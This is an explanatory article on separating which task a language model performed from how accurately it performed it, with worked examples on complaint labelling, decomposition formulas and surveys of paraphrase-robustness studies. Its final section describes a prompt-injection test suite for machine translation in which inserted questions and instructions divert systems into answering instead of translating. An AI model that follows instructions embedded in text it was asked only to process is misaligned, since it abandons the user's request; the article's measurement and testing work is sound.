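# Measuring which task a language model performed, as distinct from how accurately it performed it

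## What counts as performing a different task

Measuring which task a language model performed means deciding from its output which task it attempted. How well it performed that task is a separate question that comes afterwards. The distinction matters most when researchers reword an instruction and the score falls, because the model may have done the same task worse or done a different task.

Suppose a shop gives a model a letter from a customer whose kettle arrived broken twice, with the instruction "Summarise this complaint in one sentence." The model writes, "A customer received two broken kettles and wants a refund." When the shop rewords the instruction as "Give me this complaint in one sentence", the model writes, "Dear Ms Hale, we are very sorry about your kettles and will refund you today." This response is one sentence long and has the facts right, but it is no use to someone who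 wanted a summary. Still, it would be odd to call it a poor summary, because it is a decent reply to the customer.

A paraphrase experiment makes this comparison in bulk by giving a model the same inputs under several wordings of one instruction and comparing the outputs. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, call the part that varies an instruction template. It is a string with placeholders for the inputs, so the wording around an input can change while the input stays the same. For some of their tasks, they score outputs by exact string matching, which they consider somewhat strict but fair. This method marks an output wrong unless it is identical to the stored answer.

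An output can therefore be marked wrong for many different reasons. If the job is to label complaints DELIVERY or BILLING, a model gets the same zero for the wrong label, the right label inside a sentence, an apology to the customer or an empty line. When accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent, the experimenter knows that twenty more outputs in every hundred missed the stored answer, but not what those outputs were. Comparing the outputs with one another does not show this either. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the lists. A large distance would show that the kettle summary and the kettle apology differ, but somebody would still have to read them to find out that one is a reply.

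### Tasks, and departures from them

Here, a task is a rule that determines which outputs are acceptable for each input. This is close to the definition in Schlangen's *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), where a language task is a mapping from inputs to outputs that has to conform to a task description, usually an informal one such as "translation". The rule can accept several outputs for one input, since most letters have many good one-sentence summaries and most sentences have several good translations. The *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, written for European language-engineering projects, similarly allows two systems to count as performing one task even if their inputs or outputs are not strictly identical.

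The *requested task* is the task described in the instruction, and the experimenter fixes it before seeing any output. The *performed task* is the task for which the output would be a reasonable attempt, successful or not. The two can differ in task type, format or scope.

*Task type* is the kind of operation done on the input, such as translating, summarising, classifying or answering. The apology to Ms Hale departs from the instruction in type. *Format* is the form the output should take, such as one label, three sentences or a JSON object (text laid out so that a program can read it). A model that summarises the letter in five bullet points when the instruction asks for one sentence departs only in format. *Scope* is how much of the input the model works on and how much it does to it, compared with what the instruction asks. If the instruction is to correct the spelling in the letter,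 a model does too much if it also softens the customer's angrier sentences, and too little if it stops after the first paragraph.

*Task substitution* occurs when a model performs a different task from the one requested. A sentence reporting that the customer received two broken toasters is a failed summary, not a task substitution. The rule for summaries can't distinguish this sentence from the apology, because both outputs are unacceptable under it. We can distinguish them by asking which instruction would make each output a sensible response. An instruction to summarise would explain everything in the toaster sentence except the toasters, but almost nothing in the "Dear Ms Hale" apology.

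If any rule can count as a task, no output is ever a mistake. A summary that says "toaster" when the customer complained about a kettle would perfectly perform the task "summarise the complaint, replacing kettles with toasters". It helps to count only tasks that somebody might plausibly request for such an input, and to list them before looking at outputs, but some outputs remain ambiguous. "A customer wrote about a product" could be a very weak summary or a fair attempt at naming the topic. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) notes that tasks can exist at varying granularities. The more finely a list divides tasks, the easier it is to find a similar task that a poor output happens to fit.

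This distinction gives two measures for a set of outputs. The *on-task rate*, *p*, is the share of outputs that perform the requested task. The *on-task accuracy*, *c*, is the share of those outputs that are correct. If a model is asked to summarise 100 letters and produces 80 summaries, of which 60 are acceptable, then *p* is 0.80 and *c* is 60/80, or 0.75. A single accuracy figure of 60 per cent combines the two.

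### Hard cases

Some outputs are neither clearly a failed attempt at the requested task nor clearly a different task. A model asked for a summary may answer "I can't help with that." This doesn't attempt a summary, but it is hard to think of another task that would call for it. Benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) handle such answers in incompatible ways. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals and unreadable outputs as incorrect because an exam measures correct answers, not selective abstention. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, separates declined answers from confident errors because staff can route a declined question to a human. Refusals must be counted separately to distinguish substitution from failure. The lowest score in *Beyond Recall* (2026) is "refuses or off-base", so readers can't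 tell from that score which of the two happened.

Adding a third grade, "not attempted", does not always solve the problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) grades factual answers in its paraphrase experiment as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading prompt that *Cortex* (2026) reproduces for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, also has three grades, but its "not attempted" grade includes answers "too vague to make a factual claim", which are usually poor attempts and should count as failures. *RefusalBench* (2025) comes closer to what is needed because it determines *p* before *c*. A judge model, meaning a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs, first classifies each response as an answer attempt or a refusal, and on answerable questions only the attempts get a quality score.

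A refusal lowers the on-task rate *p* but is not a task substitution, so 1 − *p* equals the substitution rate only after outputs that attempt no task are removed. However, a refusal is on-task if it is an acceptable output for the given input. For example, if the letter is missing from the input, a competent assistant would write "There is no complaint here." *RefusalBench* likewise counts the refusal of an unanswerable question as correct if the model identifies the right kind of reason.

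A clarifying question ("Do you want this for the customer or for our files?") looks more cooperative than a refusal, so a scorer can mistake it for an answer. The scoring scale in *Beyond Recall* treated offers to disambiguate as engaged responses, although they answered nothing. In a single-turn experiment, nobody replies to the model, so a response that only asks a question leaves the requested task undone and should have its own label, separate from refusals. A response that also includes a summary is different. The judge's instructions in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) count a response as answered if it contains a substantive answer, even alongside a clarifying question. They also define a narrower label, "only answered", for responses that contain an answer and neither a question nor a refusal.

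That scheme of overlapping labels also suits an output that does both tasks, such as a one-sentence summary followed by a draft reply. A labeller forced to choose one task will choose arbitrarily. With a yes or no for each task, the labels show that the output is on-task in type and excessive in scope. The summary should count only if it is presented as a summary. Letters of apology normally restate the complaint ("You tell us that both kettles arrived broken"), and a labeller who counts that clause as a summary will hardly ever find a substitution.

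A model may also give the right answer but add an explanation nobody requested. Asked "Is this complaint about delivery? Answer yes or no", it writes "Yes" and a paragraph of reasons. The answer is correct and of the right type, but the paragraph goes beyond the requested scope and, under a strict reading of "yes or no", also breaks the format. Evaluators must set a policy on how much of this to allow. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, compute both a strict score and a loose one, which tries dropping the first or last line of a response so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. They warn that the loose score can wrongly pass a response, since dropping a line may bring an overlong one under its word limit.

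In the last hard case, the output can't show which task the model performed. If a model is told to translate "Berlin" into German and writes "Berlin", it may have translated the word or copied it, because different rules can produce the same output for some inputs. Schlangen makes a related point about datasets, that giraffe pictures with accurate descriptions exemplify the task of describing giraffe pictures better than the task of describing pictures. An experimenter can choose inputs for which the candidate tasks require different outputs. For the remaining inputs, it is cautious to credit the model with the requested task, since nothing in the output shows that it did another, but the experimenter should also report how many such outputs there were.

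### Whether format belongs to the task

Several of these verdicts depend on whether the format is part of the task, which researchers decide differently, often without saying so. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, define a task as a language-related skill that a model should demonstrate "in the context of a specific input-output format". Their example is answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. Under this definition, the multiple-choice format is part of the task, so a model that writes an essay instead of choosing an option has performed a different task.

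Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, that question answering is not a task but a format, which they define as "a way of posing a particular problem to a machine". By their test, if a number could replace every question in a dataset without changing the nature of the work, then understanding the questions was never part of the task. They are mainly concerned with the form of the input, whereas the trouble in paraphrase experiments mostly lies in the form of the output. But the same reasoning applies to outputs, whose form is not part of the task if it can change while the work stays the same.

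Subramonian and colleagues observe that the field has used "task" to mean both a format and a language-related skill. In summarisation, for example, an extractive summary copies the most important passages from the text, while an abstractive one may contain new sentences. These are two formats but arguably one skill, capturing the main points in a few statements. A model that paraphrases when it should have copied has therefore performed a different task if the experimenter means format, but arguably the same task if the experimenter means skill.

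Whether format counts as part of the task can change *p*. Suppose a model is asked to label 100 complaints DELIVERY or BILLING and identifies the right category every time, but returns 70 bare labels and 30 sentences like "This concerns a late delivery". *p* is 1.00 if format is not part of the task, but 0.70 if it is, because the 30 sentences then count as performing a different task. In practice, researchers often make this choice through their scoring method without stating it. Exact matching of the kind Mizrahi and colleagues use penalises the 30 sentences. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a judge model to decide whether a response means the same as the correct answer, and for one benchmark they instruct it to "Ignore all explanation". Their judge would presumably accept all 30.

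Neither view is right for every instruction. A program that files complaints by label will fail on a sentence that a human clerk could read without trouble. Some requirements of form are also hard to separate from the task itself. A 400-word "summary" of a 450-word letter is the wrong length, and arguably not a summary. An experimenter who records type, format and scope separately can compute *p* under either view and say which one a figure assumes. If the experimenter records only a single verdict, readers have to accept the view behind it.

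### When the rewording asks for something else

A shift in the performed task counts against the model only if the reworded request means the same thing as the original. If the shop had written "Deal with this complaint in one sentence", an apology to Ms Hale would have been a sensible response, and the shop's wording would have caused the change of task. Even "Give me this complaint in one sentence" is slightly ambiguous. Li and colleagues present two requests as equivalent in meaning: one asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, and the other asks the model to walk the user through the scan as if the user were a medical trainee. Both involve much the same kind of work, but the second omits the word "brief", and walking someone through a scan is arguably more than explaining a result. A longer answer to the second request might be what the user asked for, so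 it would be unfair to count it against the model as a departure in scope. Experimenters have ways to check whether two wordings are equivalent, and until they do so, they can't attribute a shift in *p* to the model alone.

### Judge models, balanced accuracy and kappa

Reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model to label them. The judge receives the output, usually with the instruction and sometimes with a correct answer, and returns a label ("summary", "reply", "refusal") or a score. Its labels can be wrong, so researchers measure how often by comparing them with labels they trust, normally from people.

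Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when one kind of output is rare. If 10 outputs in 100 are substitutions, a judge that labels every output on-task is right 90 times but finds no substitutions. *Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's accuracy on the positive cases (here the substitutions) and its accuracy on the negative ones. This judge gets 0 per cent of the substitutions right and 100 per cent of the other outputs, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the measure for choosing judges, partly because it does not depend on how common each class is in the test set.

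*Kappa* measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85 per cent. One calls 30 per cent of the traces abnormal and the other 45 per cent. If they labelled at random at those rates, the expected proportion of traces on which they both said "abnormal" or both said "normal" would be 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69.

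Kappa drops sharply when a class is rare. Suppose two labellers each find 5 substitutions among 100 outputs, but only one is the same. They agree on 92 outputs, but they would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is about 0.16. Collot and colleagues also point out that kappa measures consistency between labellers, not accuracy against the truth, so two judges that both mistake replies for summaries can agree perfectly.

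## How an accuracy figure hides a change of task

When a scorer marks an output correct, the output has usually performed the requested task and got it right. Occasionally it has performed some other task and happened to match the stored answer. An accuracy figure adds these together. With *p* for the on-task rate, *c* for the on-task accuracy and *s* for the share of off-task outputs that the scorer still marks correct, accuracy *A* is

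A = p·c + (1 − p)·s

Off-task outputs include refusals and empty lines as well as task substitutions. In many experiments *s* is close to zero, because an off-task output such as an apology to a customer rarely matches the stored answer to a labelling task. Accuracy is then approximately *p* times *c*, so many different pairs of *p* and *c* give the same accuracy.

Suppose the shop asks a model to label 100 complaints by department. The model returns 95 labels, 76 of them correct, so *p* is 0.95, *c* is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.76. The shop then rewords the instruction, and accuracy falls to 0.56. If *s* is zero, any of the three reworded rows in this table would produce that figure.

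| | Right label | Wrong label | Off-task | p | c | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 76 | 19 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Reworded, only p falls | 56 | 14 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Reworded, only c falls | 56 | 39 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Reworded, both fall | 56 | 24 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The shop would want a different fix for each. If only *p* has fallen, 30 complaints have no label, and asking more plainly for one might recover most of the lost points. If only *c* has fallen, asking more plainly would not help, because nearly every output is still a label and more of the labels are wrong.

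### Dividing a drop between p and c

When both have fallen, it is natural to ask how much of the drop each one caused. Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates. One country can have a higher death rate than another because more people die at each age, or because it has more old people. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing such a difference into a part due to the make-up of the population and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its formula, which multiplies the change in each group's share by the average of its two rates, and the change in each group's rate by the average of its two shares. According to *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, the method works whenever one quantity is the product of two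 others, one of them generally a composition. Accuracy qualifies, with on-task and off-task outputs as the two groups. If *s* is zero, the formula becomes

change in A = (change in p) × (average c) + (change in c) × (average p)

In the row where both *p* and *c* fall, *p* drops by 0.15 and the average *c* is 0.75. If the model refused nothing, task substitution therefore accounts for −0.15 × 0.75, or −11.25 points. *c* drops by 0.10 and the average *p* is 0.875, so lower on-task accuracy accounts for −0.10 × 0.875, or −8.75 points. Together they account for the full 20-point drop.

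The averages are a compromise that treats the two wordings alike. We could instead value the 15 lost labels at the original accuracy of 0.80, which would attribute 12 points to substitution and 8 to lower accuracy. At the new accuracy of 0.70, the split would be 10.5 and 9.5. Substitution is the larger part in both cases, but not by much. If *c* had fallen to 0.67, substitution would be the larger part at the original accuracy (12.0 points against 10.4) but the smaller part at the new accuracy (about 10.1 against 12.4). Economists have the same problem with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a regression method of which Kitagawa's is a special case. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group in that method can reverse the conclusion.

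The method needs only group totals, not records of individual cases. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this is convenient when the records are confidential, but it also limits what the result can mean. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), which uses the method to compare deaths among women and men, cautions that it is arithmetic and does not by itself identify a mechanism. The shop has a similar reason for caution, since the totals don't show which complaints lost their labels.

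### A change of task without a drop

Accuracy can also stay about the same when *p* and *c* move in opposite directions. Ray (2026) measured something close to this in *The Constraint Tax*, using small models that had to answer in JSON. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5 per cent of outputs fitted the required layout, and 12.0 per cent both fitted it and were correct. When the software blocked any text that would break the layout, every output fitted it and 11.0 per cent were correct.

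If we count format as part of the task, *p* rose from 0.615 to 1 while *c* fell from about 0.195 to 0.11. By Kitagawa's formula, the better format added 5.9 points to accuracy and the worse answers took away 6.9. These effects nearly cancel, so a reader who saw only the accuracy figures, 12.0% and 11.0%, would think almost nothing had changed. Ray changed how the software generated text, not how the instruction was worded, and most of the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so these effect sizes may not carry over to paraphrase experiments on larger models.

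On-task accuracy can even rise when the model does no better on any item. Suppose the shop's original wording again produces 95 labels, 76 of them right. Under a new wording, the model writes replies to 15 of the complaints it used to mislabel and treats the rest as before. There are now 80 labels, and the same 76 are right. Accuracy is still 0.76, but *p* has fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, and *c* has risen from 0.80 to 76/80, or 0.95.

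Under the new wording, the model only stopped labelling 15 complaints that it had been getting wrong. A researcher who reported only *c*, reasoning that a reply to a customer is no evidence about skill at labelling, would conclude that the new wording had made the model much better at labelling. Kitagawa's formula doesn't correct this error, because it gives a gain of 13.1 points from better labelling and a loss of 13.1 from substitution, although no complaint has gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

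The rewording changed which complaints count towards *c*. Medical statisticians call this truncation by death. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* illustrates it with a hypothetical trial that compares knee surgery with a non-surgical treatment and measures knee pain after 12 months. If more patients die after surgery, and if the traits that affect survival also affect pain, the survivors in the two groups are no longer the same kind of people. Comparing their pain then doesn't isolate the effect of the operation, even though the trial assigned patients at random.

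The same thing happens in evaluations of language models. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares two versions of one model on a test of social bias, where a model can give a stereotyped answer, give another answer or abstain. Stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the answers from the version with safety training. Yet that version gave stereotyped answers to only 11 questions on which the other abstained, and it did not give 827 of the other's 1,397 stereotyped answers. The share rose because the set of answered questions had changed. The paper reports these shares but does not use them as evidence of what the model prefers.

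An experiment by Faghih and colleagues shows the effect in both directions. Models wrote several rewordings of a factual question before answering it. GPT-4o's share of correct answers fell from 20.9 to 18.4 per cent, but it also attempted fewer questions, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 45 to 49 per cent. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the share of correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while accuracy on attempted questions fell from about 19 to 15 per cent. The models changed how often they declined to answer, not which task they performed, but the arithmetic is the same.

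*c* is still worth reporting, as long as nobody reads a change in it as a change in skill. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) asked models to answer in particular languages. According to automatic labels, between 52 and 74 per cent of the answers were in the requested language, depending on the question set. The paper reports separate results for those answers but calls them "conditional descriptions rather than effects", because compliance itself depends on the requested language and the model.

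### Comparing the same items under both wordings

To avoid the problem of truncation by death, statisticians would like to compare only the patients who would survive under either treatment, called always survivors. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* explains that they can't identify these patients because they observe each patient under only one treatment. The methods for estimating the effect among always survivors need assumptions that *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* describes as untestable.

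Paraphrase experiments are luckier, because a researcher can run every item under both wordings and see which items stay on-task. For the 100 complaints where accuracy stayed at 0.76, the paired results look like this:

| Original wording | Right label after rewording | Wrong label after rewording | Off-task after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 76 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Wrong label | 0 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
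| Off-task | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 76 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

The model labelled 80 complaints under both wordings and got 76 of them right each time. On-task accuracy for these complaints is therefore 0.95 both times, and the apparent improvement from 0.80 disappears. The change of task is visible in 15 other complaints, which the model labelled wrongly under the first wording and replied to under the second.

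The paired table can also show how much of the drop in accuracy came from substitution, which Kitagawa's formula could not determine. In the earlier case where both *p* and *c* fell, the formula attributed 11.25 of the 20 lost points to substitution. But if the model used to mislabel all 15 complaints that lost their labels, substitution caused none of the drop, which came entirely from 20 complaints that the model used to label correctly and now labels wrongly. If the model used to label all 15 correctly, substitution caused 15 points of the drop and new labelling errors caused the other 5. Both cases fit the same values of *p* and *c*, so only the paired results can distinguish them.

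The 80 complaints on which the model stayed on-task are a selected group, probably easier than the 15 on which it did not, so 0.95 is a poor estimate of its accuracy on complaints in general. Pairing does make the comparison between wordings fair on those 80. Some items will also switch cells by chance, because a model can give different outputs to the same prompt.

Pairing results question by question also can't reveal a change of task if the researcher records only grades. Faghih and colleagues compared the grade for each question's original wording with the most common grade across its paraphrases. For one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy on a set of factual questions was 16.9 per cent by either grade, yet the two grades differed on 23.12 per cent of the questions. The comparison revealed instability that the accuracy figure hid, but none of the three possible grades marks a change of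 task, so an answer to a different question would presumably have been graded incorrect.

### When off-task outputs score points

So far *s* has been zero. When it isn't, accuracy is even less sensitive to a change of task, because each off-task output that happens to be marked correct makes up for part of the loss. If *c* and *s* stay the same, a fall of one point in *p* lowers accuracy by only *c* − *s* points. For example, if *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.70 while *c* stays at 0.80, accuracy falls by 20 points when *s* is zero, but by only 7.5 points, from 0.785 to 0.71, when *s* is 0.5. If *s* equals *c*, accuracy would stay the same even if the model stopped doing the requested task altogether.

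A short list of possible answers is the most obvious cause of a higher *s*, because an output produced for some other reason can match the stored label by luck. One instruction that Mizrahi and colleagues tested asks the model to compare the length of two words and give the longer one, but doesn't put the words in quotation marks. A model could easily compare the things the words name instead. It would then answer "train" for "train" and "caterpillar", which is marked wrong, and "crocodile" for "ant" and "crocodile", which is marked right. Over many random pairs, it might score about 50 per cent on a task it never attempted. The answer "crocodile" doesn't show which task the model performed, so an experimenter who counts ambiguous outputs as attempts at the intended task would include some of these lucky matches in *p* and *c*.

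The program that reads the answer can also produce lucky matches. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, describes a common failure in which the program looks for the first capital letter and reads "Answer: C" as a choice of A. If a model wrote a letter beginning "A customer has written to us", the same program would read it as a choice of A and mark it correct whenever A was the right option. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a scorer that took the last option mentioned as the answer gave one model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

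A score far below the guessing level on a multiple-choice test is informative, because guessing alone earns points. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4 per cent with the instruction about word length when the two words were unquoted, and 70 per cent when Mizrahi and colleagues put quotation marks around them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 8 per cent when asked which of two words rhymes with a third, and 85 per cent when a colon replaced a comma in the question.

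A model that picks one of two words at random should be right about half the time. If on-task answers are at least that accurate, *c* is at least 0.5, and a score of 0.04 means that *p* is at most 0.04/0.5, or 0.08. On that assumption, over 90 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs were something other than a choice that the scorer could recognise. Most weren't answers about the objects, since about half of those would have scored. The model may have done some third thing, or answered in a form that the scoring script couldn't parse. (Mizrahi and colleagues found an apparent error in the script for another task in the same benchmark.) It may also have been on-task and consistently picked the wrong word, in which case the assumption about *c* fails. Somebody would have to read the outputs to find out which of these happened.

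### Large studies that report accuracy

Mizrahi and colleagues did much to establish this kind of study by running 20 models on 39 tasks, most with more than 175 checked paraphrases. This produced about 6.5 million scored outputs. Tiny edits had large and inconsistent effects. In an instruction to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the score of Flan-T5-XL from 19 to 81 per cent and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54 to 12. The wording often changed the ranking of models too.

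They concluded that researchers should test many wordings, and they proposed three summary measures: accuracy under the best wording, average accuracy over all wordings, and a score that combines the two. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 74 per cent with its best wording but averaged only 17 per cent. The model could probably find rhymes, then, and may have done something else under many of the wordings. But all three measures are calculated from accuracy, which mixes *p* and *c*, so they can't show whether it did.

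Later studies have mostly measured only accuracy. In October 2025 Navarro Carranza tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on roughly 600 school science questions from a benchmark called ARC. Each model answered the original questions and then versions reworded by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, which offset part of the loss, so more results changed than the drop suggests.

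Navarro Carranza reads the drop as a sign that the models may rely on memorised questions or superficial patterns in the wording. That may be right, but the scores come from matching a single letter to the answer key, and the paper also notes that some errors seem to come from the rigid output format and not from a lack of knowledge. Under a strict view of format, those errors lower *p*. Without a count of them under each wording, nobody can tell how much of the 6 to 10 point drop could be due to memorisation.

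*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. The researchers altered questions from existing benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, stray characters or a persona to the prompt. They tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight (downloadable) models from the Llama and Qwen families, mainly on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

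Two of the paper's headline figures are easy to misread as results about paraphrase. Average performance fell by as much as about 21 per cent, but a fall of that size came from putting quotation marks at both ends of the prompt for the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy went from 43.48 to 21.87 per cent. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, but that figure covers alterations of every kind. Paraphrasing had little effect on most models' scores. With no worked examples in the prompt, the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points, and the scores of the Qwen models and Llama 3.3 by between 0.49 and 1.18. Both Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on every kind of paraphrase than on the original questions.

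GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.66 points. The 95 per cent interval is 0.69 to 12.35, so the true loss could be slight or severe. The loss may not be specific to paraphrase either, since GPT-5 also lost 3.68 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation marks.

The scoring can't distinguish whether GPT-5 answered the paraphrased questions less accurately or more often failed to answer them as asked. Romanou and colleagues told the models to reason as they liked and then put the letter of their answer inside a pair of tags. A program took the letter from the tags and ignored everything else. A wrong letter scores zero, and so, presumably, does an output with no letter in the tags. The researchers reworded the question but not the instruction about the answer, so a missing letter seems more likely than a wholly different task. If they had reworded the instruction itself,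 there would be more reason to suspect that the model had performed a different task.

Some of the other scores suggest that outputs lacked an answer letter. When the prompt contained worked examples and quotation marks at both ends, the smallest Llama model scored 10.67 per cent. Most of these benchmarks offer four options, so a model that always picked one, even at random, should get about 25 per cent. Unless the model chose wrong answers more often than chance, many of its outputs must have contained no usable choice.

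Romanou and colleagues go beyond average accuracy by measuring how much results vary when the prompt changes. For each item and each version of the prompt, *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They split the total variance of *Y* into two terms, with *D* for the item and *P* for the version of the prompt:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The term on the left of the plus sign measures how much the items differ in their average *Y* across all versions of the prompt. It is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The term on the right measures how much *Y* varies within each item as the prompt changes, averaged over items. Its share of the total, which they call brittleness, was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include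 any random variation the models would show between runs of the same prompt.

For the shop's complaints, the formula counts a change of task the same way as a labelling error. With two wordings, an item adds 0.25 to the right-hand term if its result flips between right and wrong, and nothing otherwise. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.56 because the model writes replies to 20 complaints it had labelled correctly and 5 it had mislabelled. Twenty results flip, so the term is 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. The total variance is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.224, so brittleness is about 22 per cent. If the model instead labels those 20 complaints incorrectly, the same number of results flip and brittleness is still about 22 per cent.

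In the example where accuracy stayed at 0.76, no result flips between correct and incorrect, so brittleness is zero even though the model switched tasks on 15 of the 100 complaints. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses any case where one incorrect answer changes to another. Brittleness is therefore a fair measure of how far correctness depends on the prompt, but a low value doesn't show that the model kept to the task.

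Romanou and colleagues examined Qwen-32B's outputs on HumanEval, a benchmark where models write short programs. Altering individual words in the prompts cut the model's accuracy from 37.20 to 0.92 per cent. The model was still writing programs, but it had copied the prompt's broken spelling into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run even though the intended logic is intact. The score alone could not distinguish these failed attempts from outputs that weren't programs at all. On a set of mathematics problems, padding the prompt cut the same model's accuracy from 65.05 to 20.47 per cent. Romanou and colleagues found no obvious corruption in those outputs and concluded that the model's reasoning was unstable. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the outputs were attempts at the problem.

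Such a count is feasible even in a large study. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), researchers gave models a series of document-editing instructions and classified whether each step had carried out its instruction. Among the steps with the lowest scores, 82.3 per cent had carried it out fully or partly, so most were bad attempts at the requested edit rather than refusals or unrelated text. This is evidence against assuming that a collapse in scores usually means a change of task. However, the 82.3 per cent includes partial execution, and a model that makes only half of the requested edits has done a narrower task than the one requested. Since 16.7 per cent of all steps were partial in this way, some of the low scores may reflect such narrowing.

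## Recognising the task type from the output

To count on-task outputs in a large experiment, researchers need a procedure that identifies the task type from an output. The one that requires the least preparation is a rule about the text itself. Others require specially chosen inputs, a sample output for every task the model might have performed, or another model that predicts the request from the output.

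### Surface rules

A surface rule checks for a feature that appears in nearly all outputs of one type and almost no outputs of other types. If the shop asks for a summary and the output begins with "Dear", the model probably wrote a reply instead.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, needed a rule for recognising the task from the output because their models sometimes answered questions they should have translated. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that tests whether models give true answers. They used a translation-only model to produce German, French, Romanian and Russian versions, discarded the bad ones, and asked several families of language models to translate into or out of English. In one condition, they added a sentence before each question telling the model to answer it instead of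 translating it. Some models answered questions even without that sentence, more often when the question was in English.

BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. It turned out to be useless for finding outputs that answered a question instead of translating it. For the reference "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?", a good translation with "films" for "movies" and "offensiveness" for "being offensive" scored 23. The output "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" answers the question, but it scored 39 because it repeats the last six words of the reference.

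Sun and Miceli-Barone counted an output as a success if it showed signs of translating the question, however badly, and as a failure if it answered the question, truthfully or not. Since every reference translation ended with a question mark, they measured the share of outputs that did too. They called this share "question mark accuracy", but it estimates the on-task rate *p*, because a terrible translation that ends with a question mark counts the same as a good one.

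The rule then failed on Llama 2. When this model had to translate out of English with no worked example in the prompt, a high share of its outputs ended in a question mark, but its BLEU score was under 10. The low score gave the researchers a reason to read the outputs, and they found that the model was repeating the question in English. A copied question keeps its question mark, so the rule counted copying as translation. With T5, another model family, a sudden drop in the measure looked like a switch to answering, but the outputs were blank. The researchers found both errors only by reading outputs.

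*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) describes a later version of the test, which kept the question-mark rule and added other checks. One program identified the language of each output, another compared the output with reference translations and reference answers, and a judge model labelled it a translation, an answer or something else. Miceli-Barone and Sun applied these checks to the systems in that year's WMT translation competition. The table gives the results in per cent for four systems translating plain questions from English into Russian.

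| System | Ends in a question mark | Is in Russian | Closer to the translation than to the answers (BLEU) | Judged a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 91.1 | 96.5 |
| Dubformer | 99.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| CycleL | 98.8 | 97.6 | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| TSU-HITs | 55.3 | 96.9 | 71.7 | 78.8 |

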